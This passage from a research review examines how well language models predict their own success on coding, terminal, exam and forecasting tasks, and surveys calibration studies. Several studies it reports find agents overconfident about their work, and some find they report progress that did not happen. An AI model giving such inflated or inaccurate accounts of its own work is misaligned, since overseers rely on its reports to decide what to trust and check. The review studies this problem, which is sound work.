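Barkan and colleagues had expected reasoning models to make better predictions on these tasks, which were too long to solve in hidden reasoning, so the researchers could leave it on. The reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse. The experiments had no human baseline, so they don't show whether programmers would forecast their own success more accurately.

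### Newer models on terminal tasks

Barkan and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025. In *Blind Spots* (October 2026), Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary repeated the basic measurement with three newer models on terminal tasks, in which an agent types commands to configure systems, repair software or process data. They compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with downloadable weights, with Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, which are small enough to run on a consumer device. Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training for terminal work. Each model read only the task description and estimated its chance of success before taking any action.

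All three models were overconfident. The table shows their results on TBLite, a set of 100 tasks. Each average forecast is the model's pass rate plus the reported gap. The last column shows the Brier score each model would have received if it had forecast its own pass rate for every task.

| Model | Pass rate | Average forecast | Gap in points | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
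| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 13 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 22 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 38 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points. All three models lowered their forecasts, but by less than their success rates fell.

The gaps run in the same direction as in the earlier experiments, and the largest are about the size of the gap that Kaddour and colleagues found in reviewers of finished patches. The sizes aren't strictly comparable, because the tasks differ and because a gap can't exceed the model's failure rate. GLM-5.2 fails 27% of the TBLite tasks, so it can be overconfident by at most 27 points. Its gap of 13 points is about half that maximum, and Tmax-9B's gap of 22 is about half of its maximum of 45. GLM-5.2's gap may therefore be smaller more because it succeeds at more tasks than because it is better at predicting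 its failures.

The three pass rates span 31 percentage points, but the average forecasts span only 9, and Qwen3.5-9B's average forecast is slightly higher than that of the stronger Tmax-9B. For example, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success on a task about authentication over a web connection, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Their forecasts did differ on another task, where Qwen3.5-9B forecast 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 forecast 96% and succeeded 29 times.

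Worse, the last two columns of the table show that each model would have scored better by ignoring the tasks and always forecasting its own pass rate. Overconfidence explains only part of the difference. Lowering every forecast by the model's average error would reduce the Brier scores to about 0.19, 0.25 and 0.26, which range from barely better to slightly worse than the constant forecasts' scores. A model can't work out its pass rate from a task description, though, so someone has to run it on similar tasks first and record the results.

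### Forecasting benchmark scores from descriptions

In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2026) collected 2,290 scores from research papers, most of them for well-known commercial models. For each score, they described the task, the data and how the original researchers had prompted and graded the model, but left out the dataset's name and all results. A forecaster then predicted the score on a scale from 0 to 100.

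GPT-5's predictions were off by an average of 14.6 points on scores published in 2025, after the forecasting models' training data ended. Guessing the test set's average score every time would have been off by 23.0. GPT-5's average error fell to 9.9 on predictions it gave with high confidence. On a subset of the scores, human experts' forecasts were off by 19.6 points and GPT-5's by 13.6. The other models Park and colleagues tested, smaller ones from the Qwen family, did little better than guessing the average.

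These forecasts show that a strong forecaster can predict some aspects of how language models perform on tasks. But benchmark averages are easier to forecast than single attempts, and GPT-5 was predicting older models whose performance many papers had described. Its errors were smaller for GPT-4 than for the newer GPT-4o, and Park and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-5 had seen more of GPT-4's results in training.

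### Training runs and research agents

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, come closest to measuring how much a record helps, though mostly for a different kind of task. They took 682 real language-model training runs and showed a forecaster the first fifth of each run's progress curve, along with the run's settings, a description and parts of the code. The forecaster had to predict the rest of the curve. Some curves track loss, the model's error during training, and are mostly smooth, while others track reward, the score a model earns in training by trial and error, and are noisy.

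Skill here is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's error to the error from repeating the last observed value. A skill of 0 is no better than repeating that value, and 0.66 means that about a third of the error remains. On loss curves, the strongest language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 0.66, against 0.62 for the best curve fitter, a program that extrapolates the numbers without any information about the experiment. On reward curves, Claude Opus 5 reached 0.43 and the best curve fitter 0.13. Without the description and code, Claude Opus 5's skill was 0.33, so that information accounted for about a third of its lead.

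Language models can also predict effects that the curve doesn't yet show. The researchers trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that froze part of the model after the observed fifth of the run. From a description of each run, both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly picked the run that would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs that differed only in this change. Choosing the run that was ahead at the time would have been right in 46% of pairs. But all 36 pairs involved the same change, so this is closer to one correct prediction than to 36. Failures were harder to predict. The two language models could tell a run that was about to fail from a healthy one with an AUROC of 0.73, but further ahead this fell to between 0.61 and 0.67.

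For 125 runs, Zhao and colleagues then gave GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of the three runs in a database with the most similar settings, leaving out any from the same set of experiments. This cut the error on loss curves by 39% when the database held 1,726 runs, and by 10%, which could be chance, when it held only 17. The larger database helped because it held closer matches. A numerical program given the same three curves did about as well as the language model (a skill of 0.82 against 0.80), so most of the benefit came from the past runs themselves.

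Letting the models do more work helped much less than giving them more information. When they could open the files, run Python and search the literature, their skill changed by at most 0.11, at 2 to 18 times the cost of a single answer.

The results for research agents were weaker. These agents try one idea after another, and their progress curves show the best score reached so far. No forecaster given the first 5–20% of a single run did better than repeating the last value. Skill was −0.11 for GPT-5.6 Sol, −0.05 for Claude Opus 5 and −0.08 for the curve fitter, none clearly different from 0. The curves rise in steps with long flat stretches between them, and the language models forecast gains that did not happen. Adding the task description and the agent's settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 27%, and settings from a run on another task were just as useful as the correct ones.

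Several runs of the same task were much more informative. Given the first fifth of every run, the two language models forecast the runs' median final score with a skill of 0.33 and 0.34, about the same as a simple statistical method. They ranked tasks by remaining improvement better than any statistical method did, with rank correlations of 0.72 and 0.69 against 0.54 for the best of those. GPT-5.6 Sol's correlation rose from 0.42 with two runs per task to 0.63 with eight. When the models had only the task description, their error in forecasting the final score was four to five times as large, no doubt partly because the early scores show what range to expect.

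### World events

Many systems that forecast world events are also agents, but they have far more information to look up. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Half of ForecastBench's questions are about published data series, such as share prices, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The top system, from the company Cassi, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, filters it, and combines forecasts from several models.

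The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts, objects that these superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, which is not how superforecasters normally work. It also points out that one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt.

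Live tournaments avoid the problem of an old human baseline. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters from the site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In the 2026 individual ranking, they still took the top four places. De Neufville (2026), who works with one of the competing companies, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a separate Metaculus tournament in August 2026.

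*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes AI forecasters as equal to or better than top humans on standard questions, but probably still behind superforecasters on conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the stock market. Both human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, which are famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Past systems are a poor guide to new ones when the technology changes this fast, which also makes it hard to predict a new agent's success from the records of older agents.

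### What the better forecasters have

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, tested which parts of a strong forecasting system mattered. The tests used ForecastBench questions from late 2025 whose answers were already known, with filters to keep later information out of the search results. Such filters matter because tests on past events can reward a model for having seen the outcome, as Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*.

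Murphy scored forecasts with the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − the square root of the Brier score), so higher is better and always forecasting 0.5 scores 50. Removing web search lowered the system's score by 4.6 points. Adding the market price, which is the crowd's estimate, raised it by 3.7 points overall and by 7.1 on the market questions. On those questions, the Brier score was about 0.10 without search, 0.05 with search, and 0.025 with both search and the market price.

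Recorded base rates added almost nothing once the system could search, since it could find figures closer to the question. For a version with neither search nor tools, they lowered the index on the data questions from 59.8 to 51.9, because they described broad groups of questions rather than the one it had to answer. But a formula that used only market prices and base rates, with no language model, scored 69.9 overall. Cassi's system scored 70.8 and GPT-5 scored 70.2, neither significantly better than the formula. Murphy's complete system scored highest, at 73.8, and was significantly better than the formula. Most of the accuracy was therefore available from existing records.

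A model predicting its own success at a coding task has much less information than these systems. It is given the task, but no market price, pass rate or list of similar tasks it has attempted. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because developers have engineered the event forecasters carefully and often average several forecasts, while the coding models answered one short prompt. But forecasts also improved in tests that changed only the information provided. GPT-5.6 Sol made better forecasts of training runs when its prompt included related runs, Murphy's system did better with search and market prices, and forecasts for research agents improved greatly with early results from several runs.

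Models can predict benchmark averages and groups of agent runs fairly well, so their weakness is mainly in forecasting without a relevant record. Two results don't fit this explanation. In the contract experiment, most models did not lower their forecasts enough, even though they had a short record of their own failures. With single research-agent runs, models had the start of the run they were forecasting and still did no better than a forecast that repeated the last value. The curve fitter failed there too, so the early part of the run may contain too little information about the rest.

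## Experiments that give the same model both tasks

The judges and forecasters described so far used different models, tasks and prompts, so comparing their scores can't show how much the two abilities differ. A fair comparison keeps the model and the tasks the same and changes only whether the model sees the answer. In most such experiments, seeing the answer helps models tell successes from failures, though often only a little. Software patches that a model can read but not run may be an exception. Three leading models were slightly better at ranking their successes above their failures before seeing the patch than after, although the differences could be due to chance.

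### How P(True) and P(IK) began

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues gave both tasks to a family of models with up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). To measure P(True), they showed a model a question and one of its own answers, and asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model gave to "(A)". To measure P(IK), they added an extra output to the model and trained it on questions the model had already attempted 30 times. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know".

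Both measures worked fairly well. Answers that the largest model gave a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. On new trivia questions, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.86. Chance affects that score less than it would a score for single attempts, because a question counted as known if the model got it right in more than half of the 30 attempts.

The accuracy of P(IK) depended heavily on whether its training data included results from similar tasks. When it was trained on trivia alone, its AUROC was only 0.61 on LAMBADA, a test in which the model fills in a missing word in a story, and it gave almost every question a low probability. When the training data also included results from LAMBADA, arithmetic and programming, the AUROC rose to 0.85. P(IK) also rose when the prompt contained relevant information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame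 dates from 2013, it was 18% without any added text and 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question.

Kadavath and colleagues observed that larger models improved more at judging their answers than at producing them, and concluded that verification has an advantage over generation. This compares judging with answering, not with forecasting. Their results can't be used to measure the gap between P(True) and P(IK) either, because they obtained P(True) by prompting the model and P(IK) by training it.

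### Exam questions with and without the answer

Xiao and colleagues removed that difference by training every predictor the same way. They collected answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and trained language models to output "yes" or "no" for whether an answer was right. Some predictors received only the question and the name of the model answering it. Others also received the letter the model had chosen, or its full response, which averaged about 200 tokens and often included reasoning.

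The table shows how well a predictor built on the small model Qwen3-8B predicted the results of Llama3.1-8B on about 3,500 test questions. One version learned from Llama3.1-8B's record of about 10,000 answers, and the other from the records of eight models.

| What the predictor saw | Accuracy, one record | AUROC, one record | Accuracy, eight records | AUROC, eight records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
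| Question only | 70.4% | 0.735 | 72.0% | 0.781 |
| Question and answer letter | 74.5% | 0.810 | 78.9% | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 79.2% | 0.857 | 82.0% | 0.890 |

Each addition helped. The letter lets a predictor check the chosen answer against its own knowledge of the subject. The full response also shows how the model reached that answer and how confident its wording was.

A predictor that always says "yes" is right as often as the answering model is, which for most of these models is well above 50%. Xiao and colleagues compare the 72.0% accuracy with random guessing instead, and point out that it is 22 points better. They report exam scores for two larger models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, so those results can be compared with always saying "yes". They trained each of these models to predict both its own results and the other's.

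| Answering model (exam score) | Predictor | Accuracy, question only | Accuracy, full response | AUROC, question only | AUROC, full response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B (78.3%) | Llama3-70B | 77.6% | 80.7% | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B (78.3%) | Qwen2.5-72B | 78.2% | 84.4% | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (83.5%) | Llama3-70B | 82.8% | 84.4% | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (83.5%) | Qwen2.5-72B | 83.1% | 84.6% | 0.763 | 0.838 |

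All four question-only accuracies are slightly below the answering model's exam score. With 3,500 questions, the differences are small enough to be chance, but by this measure the predictors were no better than always saying "yes". Even with the full response, predictions about Qwen2.5-72B were only about one point more accurate than always saying "yes".

The AUROCs show that the question-only predictors had still learned something. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right and 60% of hard ones, and an exam has equal numbers of each. Success is more likely than failure on every question, so the best yes-or-no prediction is always "yes", which is right 75% of the time. A predictor that can tell easy questions from hard ones can't improve on that accuracy, but it has an AUROC of 0.70. It could still be used, for example, to choose which answers a person should check.

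Seeing the response raised the AUROC in all four rows, by 0.04 to 0.12. Some of this gain may come from removing chance, but that can't explain why Qwen2.5-72B gained three times as much as Llama3-70B from seeing the same Llama answers (0.122 against 0.041). Qwen2.5-72B knows more of the exam material, so it can recognise more of the mistakes.

### What training and past results add

Training can matter more than seeing the answer. When Xiao and colleagues asked Llama3-70B to judge its own full responses without training it for the task, its AUROC was 0.584. After training, the same model reached 0.747 when it saw only the question. Comparing a trained forecaster with an untrained judge would therefore make forecasting look easier than judging.

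Records of other models helped too. In the first table, moving from one record to eight raised the question-only AUROC by 0.046, because models tend to find the same questions hard. With full responses the gain was 0.033, but part of that came from the extra training that eight records provide. When both versions trained until they stopped improving, the gain fell to 0.018 (from 0.894 to 0.912).

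A model can also use past results without being trained on them. For each question, the researchers put the five most similar past questions into the prompt, with the answers and whether they were right. This raised the AUROC of Qwen3-32B's judgments of Gemma3-27B's answers from 0.725 to 0.796. The examples did not improve the judgments of the smaller Qwen3-8B.

Training on a record from one exam helped less with calibration on another. Xiao and colleagues trained the eight-record predictor only on MMLU, then tested it on TriviaQA, a trivia test. It ranked answers as well as a predictor trained on trivia (both AUROCs were about 0.90), but its probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 10.5 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the trivia-trained predictor. Adjusting the probabilities with results from just 5% of the trivia data reduced that error to 3.1 points.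 For a new kind of task, a small record may be enough to correct forecasts that are too high or too low overall, even if it is too small for a model to learn which tasks are hard.

Having the answering model's past results improved predictions more than using that model as the predictor. In the second table, Llama3-70B predicted its own results no better than Qwen2.5-72B predicted them, with or without the response. Qwen2.5-72B predicted its own results better than Llama3-70B did, but it was also better at predicting Llama3-70B's. In tests without training, Qwen3-8B was the best of five predictors for all five models, and its AUROC was lowest for its own results. Kadavath and colleagues had found a slight advantage for self-prediction in one of two models. For that model, predictors reached an AUROC of 0.872 when built on the model itself and 0.846 when built on the other one. For the second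 model, the two scores were almost identical. These experiments tested only predictions of success, not other knowledge models may have of their own behaviour.

### Newer models without training

Xiao and colleagues used models with at most 72 billion parameters, most of them released in 2024 or early 2025. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested two more capable models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using prompts alone. Each model first estimated its chance of solving a problem, then solved it in a separate request, and finally estimated the probability that its answer was right. The problems were 750 trivia questions, 500 maths problems and 400 logic puzzles.

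| Model and task | AUROC before | AUROC after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4, maths | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maths | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.46 |

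The AUROC rose in five of the six rows, but the 95% confidence intervals overlapped in all of those except Claude's maths row. Before Claude solved the maths problems, its predictions of which ones it would get right were no better than chance. On logic puzzles, seeing its answer made Claude's probabilities much worse. Kale suggests that writing out a long argument can create false certainty.

The set-up may also have exaggerated the benefit of seeing the answer. The models' output was limited to 450 tokens, which is short for a worked solution to a hard problem. If the limit cut off some solutions, a model judging an unfinished answer could easily see that the answer had failed, but a model forecasting success wasn't told about the limit in its prompt.

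*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) reports nearly the same scores for these two models, so the two papers are not independent evidence about them. The papers' results also differ on logic puzzles, where solving the problem first hurt Claude's estimates in *Beyond Calibration*. The average gap between Claude's stated probabilities and the observed frequencies after solving is 0.47 in that paper but 0.27 in Kale's, an improvement on 0.34 before solving. Claude's AUROC falls after solving in both.

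The second paper adds five smaller models with downloadable weights, tested on trivia, logic and maths. In all 15 combinations of model and subject, the AUROC was higher after the model had answered, by 0.02 to 0.08. Most of these differences are individually within the margin of error, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be chance.

Kale also trained simple formulas to predict success from the models' internal activity. These formulas had average AUROCs of 0.70 on trivia, 0.63 on logic and 0.63 on maths when applied before the model answered. The probabilities that the models themselves stated after answering had average AUROCs of about 0.66, 0.59 and 0.62. As with Llama3-70B, a trained forecaster did better than an untrained judge. Applying such formulas after the answer raised the averages to 0.76, 0.72 and 0.67.

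### Coding agents before and after the patch

Kaddour and colleagues ran the comparison on agents and got a different result. They took 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted each task. A second agent built on the same model then estimated the probability of success. In one condition it saw the task and the code but no solution, and in another it also saw the finished patch. In both conditions it could read and search files but not run the code.

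In a third condition, the researchers prompted the reviewer to look for bugs in the patch before giving a probability. The table shows all three conditions, with overconfidence in percentage points.

| Model (pass rate) | AUROC: before / after / bug-finding | Overconfidence: before / after / bug-finding | Brier score: before / after / bug-finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | 0.62 / 0.58 / 0.55 | 35 / 39 / 26 | 0.33 / 0.40 / 0.31 |
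| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | 0.53 / 0.51 / 0.57 | 77 / 55 / 40 | 0.77 / 0.65 / 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | 0.64 / 0.55 / 0.64 | 37 / 34 / 20 | 0.34 / 0.36 / 0.26 |

For all three models, the AUROC was higher before seeing the patch than in the ordinary review after it, but the differences are small compared with the uncertainty. GPT's 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the patch and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Claude's runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before and from 0.42 to 0.67 after. If seeing the patch made no difference, the AUROC would still be higher in the same condition for all three models about one time in four, and more often if their results on the shared tasks are correlated. Narrowing the intervals from about 0.12 on each side to 0.03 would take roughly 16 times as many tasks.

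It is therefore uncertain whether seeing a patch makes these models worse at predicting success. The results are better evidence that it didn't help much. The ordinary reviews were close to guessing, which is surprising because a competent judge should do clearly better than a forecaster, since the outcome no longer depends on chance. Every Brier score in the table is also worse than the model would have got by giving its own pass rate as the probability for every task (0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude).

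Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from what makes the task hard. One task was to add a dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser. Before seeing a patch, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success and named the main risk, which was that the agent would have to know the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the underlying browser software, without being able to look it up. The reviewer saw a patch with sensible logic and gave it 82%, but the patch failed.

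The qutebrowser case shows how a patch can mislead a reviewer, but the average estimates don't show that this happened often. If patches generally reassured reviewers as in that case, the average should rise once the patch is visible. It rose by only 4 points for GPT and fell by 3 for Claude and 22 for Gemini, although Gemini's average before the patch was 99% and could hardly have risen.

### Estimates during the run

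The researchers also had an agent read each unfinished run after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, Claude's fell from 0.62 to 0.52, and GPT's stayed near 0.53. All three models became less confident as the runs went on, but GPT's confidence fell nearly as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, and Claude's fell slightly more in the successful runs.

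Claude's average estimate was 58% after a quarter of the run and 17% after three quarters, below its pass rate of 27%. In the ordinary review of the finished patch, it rose to 61%. The prompt for unfinished runs included an instruction to look for signs of confusion, which the prompt for ordinary reviews didn't have. Barkan and colleagues, who asked working agents about their own chances, had found that the Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked. A model's average estimate seems to depend greatly on what it is instructed to look for, so a low average isn't evidence that the model has detected a problem.

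### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

The bug-finding prompt reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points compared with the ordinary review. It may have helped the reviewer find real faults, which would lower its estimates more for broken patches than for working ones. Or it may have lowered every estimate by about the same amount, which would bring the average closer to a low pass rate without helping to identify the broken patches.

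Kaddour and colleagues tested this by measuring how far the estimates fell for each group.

| Model | Fall for working patches, in points | Fall for broken patches, in points | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 | 12 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 | 18 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 16 | 0.09 |

For GPT, the bug-finding prompt only lowered every estimate, which a formula fitted to past outcomes can also do. The researchers tested Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that converts stated probabilities into observed frequencies. Its average calibration error was 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the prompt. The prompt seems to have added information for Gemini and Claude, whose AUROCs rose by 0.06 and 0.09, but neither increase is statistically significant.

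The bug-finding review was useful on a task from Open Library, an online book catalogue. The task was to make search results include a certain identifier, and the patch added one line to fetch it. The ordinary reviewer found the patch plausible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer traced the data further and found that a later function would leave the identifier out of the results. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

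The instruction to find bugs may not be the only cause of such improvements. Bug-finding reviews averaged 23.4 steps and cost $0.52, compared with 12.7 steps and $0.23 for ordinary reviews. A neutral prompt that made the reviewer work as long might have done just as well.

### When seeing the answer helps

Extra information can't hurt a forecaster that uses it properly, because the forecaster could always ignore it. If a model really predicts worse after seeing a patch, it must be neglecting better evidence that it already had. In the earlier example with pass rates of 0.7 and 0.3, knowing which tasks are easier gives an AUROC of 0.70. Suppose a reviewer goes only by whether a patch looks right, and 90% of working patches and 80% of broken ones look right to it. Its AUROC is 0.55. Combining this impression with knowledge of the task's difficulty would raise its AUROC to 0.72. A reviewer that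 checked patches more accurately, still accepting 90% of working ones but only 20% of broken ones, would reach 0.85 without knowing the task's difficulty.

On this account, the two main studies don't conflict. Seeing the answer helped in Xiao and colleagues' study because a model that knows the subject can check a multiple-choice answer. A model that can't run a 100-line patch, or look up the name of a setting, may have to judge the patch mostly by how it looks. The studies also differ in training, since Kaddour's reviewers had no labelled examples to learn from. But Kale's models had none either, and they usually improved after seeing their answers.

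Other results fit this explanation. Kale also asked the two larger models 201 questions in Marathi, an Indian language, about local news. Native speakers had written the questions. The models had little information about these events, and even after answering, their AUROCs were only 0.58 and 0.62. Translating the ordinary trivia, maths and logic questions into Marathi had changed calibration much less, so the language was probably not the main problem. In a sample of 200 wrong answers from the larger study, the models were most confident about those that contained invented facts. They put the chance that these answers were right at 84% before answering and 76% afterwards, so reading the invented facts did little to help the models detect them.

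A model may also trust an answer because it is its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's, whether or not it was right. Some wrong answers got up to 60% confidence as the model's own and near 0 as the user's. This bias could have affected Kale's results, because the prompt told the models that the answer was theirs, but it is less likely to explain the coding results. When Kaddour and colleagues swapped patches between models on 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident about both sets.

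Agents that can see the effects of their actions have more evidence to check. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that control an agent in simulated homes and offices, with tasks such as putting a key on a table. After each action, the model received a camera image and a text description of the visible objects, including whether a television was on, for example. The models' forecasts of the final outcome became more accurate as the task went on. Part of this improvement arose because later forecasts came after chance events that no forecast made at the start could have anticipated, such as the simulator making an action fail or moving an object.

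Even with this feedback, the models often reported progress when nothing had changed, and failed to detect when the agent undid earlier progress, such as by dropping the key. They also overestimated their progress more in the later stages. The next image or description usually contained the information needed to correct these mistakes, so a model that can check a result won't necessarily do so.

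## Why knowing the task is not knowing the agent

One explanation for weak forecasts is that language models know a lot about tasks and very little about the agents that attempt them. The argument runs as follows:

1. Whether an attempt succeeds depends on how well the task suits the agent.
2. A judge can manage with knowledge of the task, because the finished answer already contains whatever the agent contributed.
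3. A forecaster that has no facts about the agent must use something else instead. It can assume that the agent resembles itself, or it can rely on a generic picture of AI assistants.
4. Neither substitute contains what is particular to this agent, so the forecast misses it.

People who write school tests would accept that difficulty "inherently depends on who answers, not just what is asked", as Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) write in *Take Out Your Calculators*. Item response theory rests on the same idea. A judge who can check an answer doesn't need to know who gave it. It is less certain that a model predicting success substitutes either itself or a generic picture for the agent, but researchers can test this because the two substitutes lead to different mistakes. A model that assumes the agent resembles itself should overrate weaker agents, and its forecasts should fit its own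 results better than the agent's. A model that relies on a generic picture should make much the same forecast for every agent.

### The curse of knowledge

People find it hard to set aside what they know when they predict how someone less informed will do. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, called this the curse of knowledge, a term they credit to Robin Hogarth. They described the informed person's estimate as a weighted average:

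estimate of the other person's forecast = w × (what the informed person knows) + (1 − w) × (the other person's actual forecast)

Suppose investors forecast that a company will earn $3.40 a share, and it earns $3.66. Someone who knows the result and guesses that the investors had forecast $3.53 has a w of 0.5. Without the curse, w would be 0.

In one experiment, 51 business students forecast the 1980 earnings of eight companies from investment reports. Other students saw the same reports plus the true 1980 earnings, and estimated the first group's average forecast. Their estimates were biased towards the true figure, even though they were paid for accuracy. Telling them the first group's actual average after each company made little difference, but trading with each other in a market cut the bias by about half.

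A later experiment comes closer to testing forecasts of an agent's success. Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006), in *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*, gave 14 people up to ten minutes to solve a puzzle. They took 422 seconds on average, counting ten minutes for the eight who never solved it. People who saw only the puzzle predicted 281 seconds, and people who also knew the solution predicted 216. Predictors earned a cent for every second they predicted, but nothing if they overshot the solver's time. This rule didn't reward them for stating the time they expected, so the difference between the two groups is better evidence than how far their predictions fell below 422.

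Many people don't seem to expect this effect. When 53 others could tie their pay to a predictor who knew the solution or to one who didn't, 62% chose the one who knew, and those predictors earned less. In a second experiment, almost a third of participants paid for a solution that made their predictions worse. Feedback on how other people had performed reduced the effect.

A model that can solve a task is in the same position as the informed predictor. If the curse of knowledge also affects models, greater ability could make a model better at judging answers but worse at predicting whether weaker agents will succeed.

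### Predicting what students find hard

Exams are a good way to test this because thousands of students have already answered the questions, so we know which ones are hard. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to rate the difficulty of questions from a medical licensing exam, an English reading test, and the verbal and maths parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. The models saw each question with its correct answer, like the people who knew the puzzle's solution.

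The models' ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with the difficulty for students, where 1 is a perfect ordering. The smallest models did worst, with 0.04 for Llama2-7B, but among the stronger models, the more capable ones were not reliably better. GPT-4.1 reached 0.44, while the more capable GPT-5 reached only 0.34. The models' ratings agreed more with each other than with the students' results, and they clustered at the easy end of the scale.

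Newer models show the same pattern. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) had models label reading and writing questions as easy, medium or hard. GPT-4.1 recognised 43% of the hard questions, GPT-5.4 recognised 5%, and GPT-5 recognised none. The newer models came closer to GPT-4.1 at ranking the questions by difficulty, with rank correlations of 0.46 for GPT-5 and 0.40 for GPT-5.4, against 0.50 to 0.60 for GPT-4.1, depending on its settings. Much of their error therefore came from rating nearly every question too easy. GPT-5's labels were also more accurate when it did the least reasoning. The curse of knowledge would explain this if working through a question makes it look easier, but the experiment didn't test this cause.

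The low difficulty ratings fit the idea that models judge questions by their own ability instead of the students'. In Li and colleagues' study, more than 90% of the models solved 70% of the medical questions that students found hardest. A model that relied on its own experience would rate almost all of them easy.

But the order of the ratings fits this idea poorly. If models rated difficulty by their own experience, they should give higher ratings to the questions they get wrong. Li and colleagues found that the ratings separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of only 0.56, and 0.67 for GPT-5. The models saw the correct answer when they rated each question, which may have kept them from recognizing what they would find hard. Even so, the ratings matched other models' ratings better than they matched the model's own errors, which looks more like a shared view of difficulty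 than self-projection.

### Asking models to imitate students

Describing the test-taker to a model did not reliably improve its ratings of questions. Li and colleagues asked models to rate questions from the point of view of a weak, average or strong student, and each role improved some models' ratings and worsened others'. Averaging the ratings across all the roles helped more, raising GPT-5's correlation from 0.34 to 0.47, but the researchers attribute this to averaging out noise. When the models had to answer questions as a weak student, their accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 scored 97.6% on the verbal SAT questions as itself and 97.8% as a weak student.

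Wang and colleagues also found mixed effects across models, but the weak-student role helped GPT-5. Its rank correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.50, and it began to label some questions as hard.

Acquaye and colleagues predicted the percentage of pupils who would answer a question correctly much better by simulating a class than by asking models directly. They used 631 maths questions from a national US assessment of pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12. When they asked models for the percentage directly, the correlation with the real percentages was close to zero for every model. They then had models answer each question as 300 pupils, of whom 25% were below the basic level, 35% basic, 25% proficient and 15% advanced. They gave the models a description of what pupils at each level can do. The share of simulated pupils who answered correctly, averaged over three of Google's Gemma models, correlated with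 the real share at 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 in the three grades.

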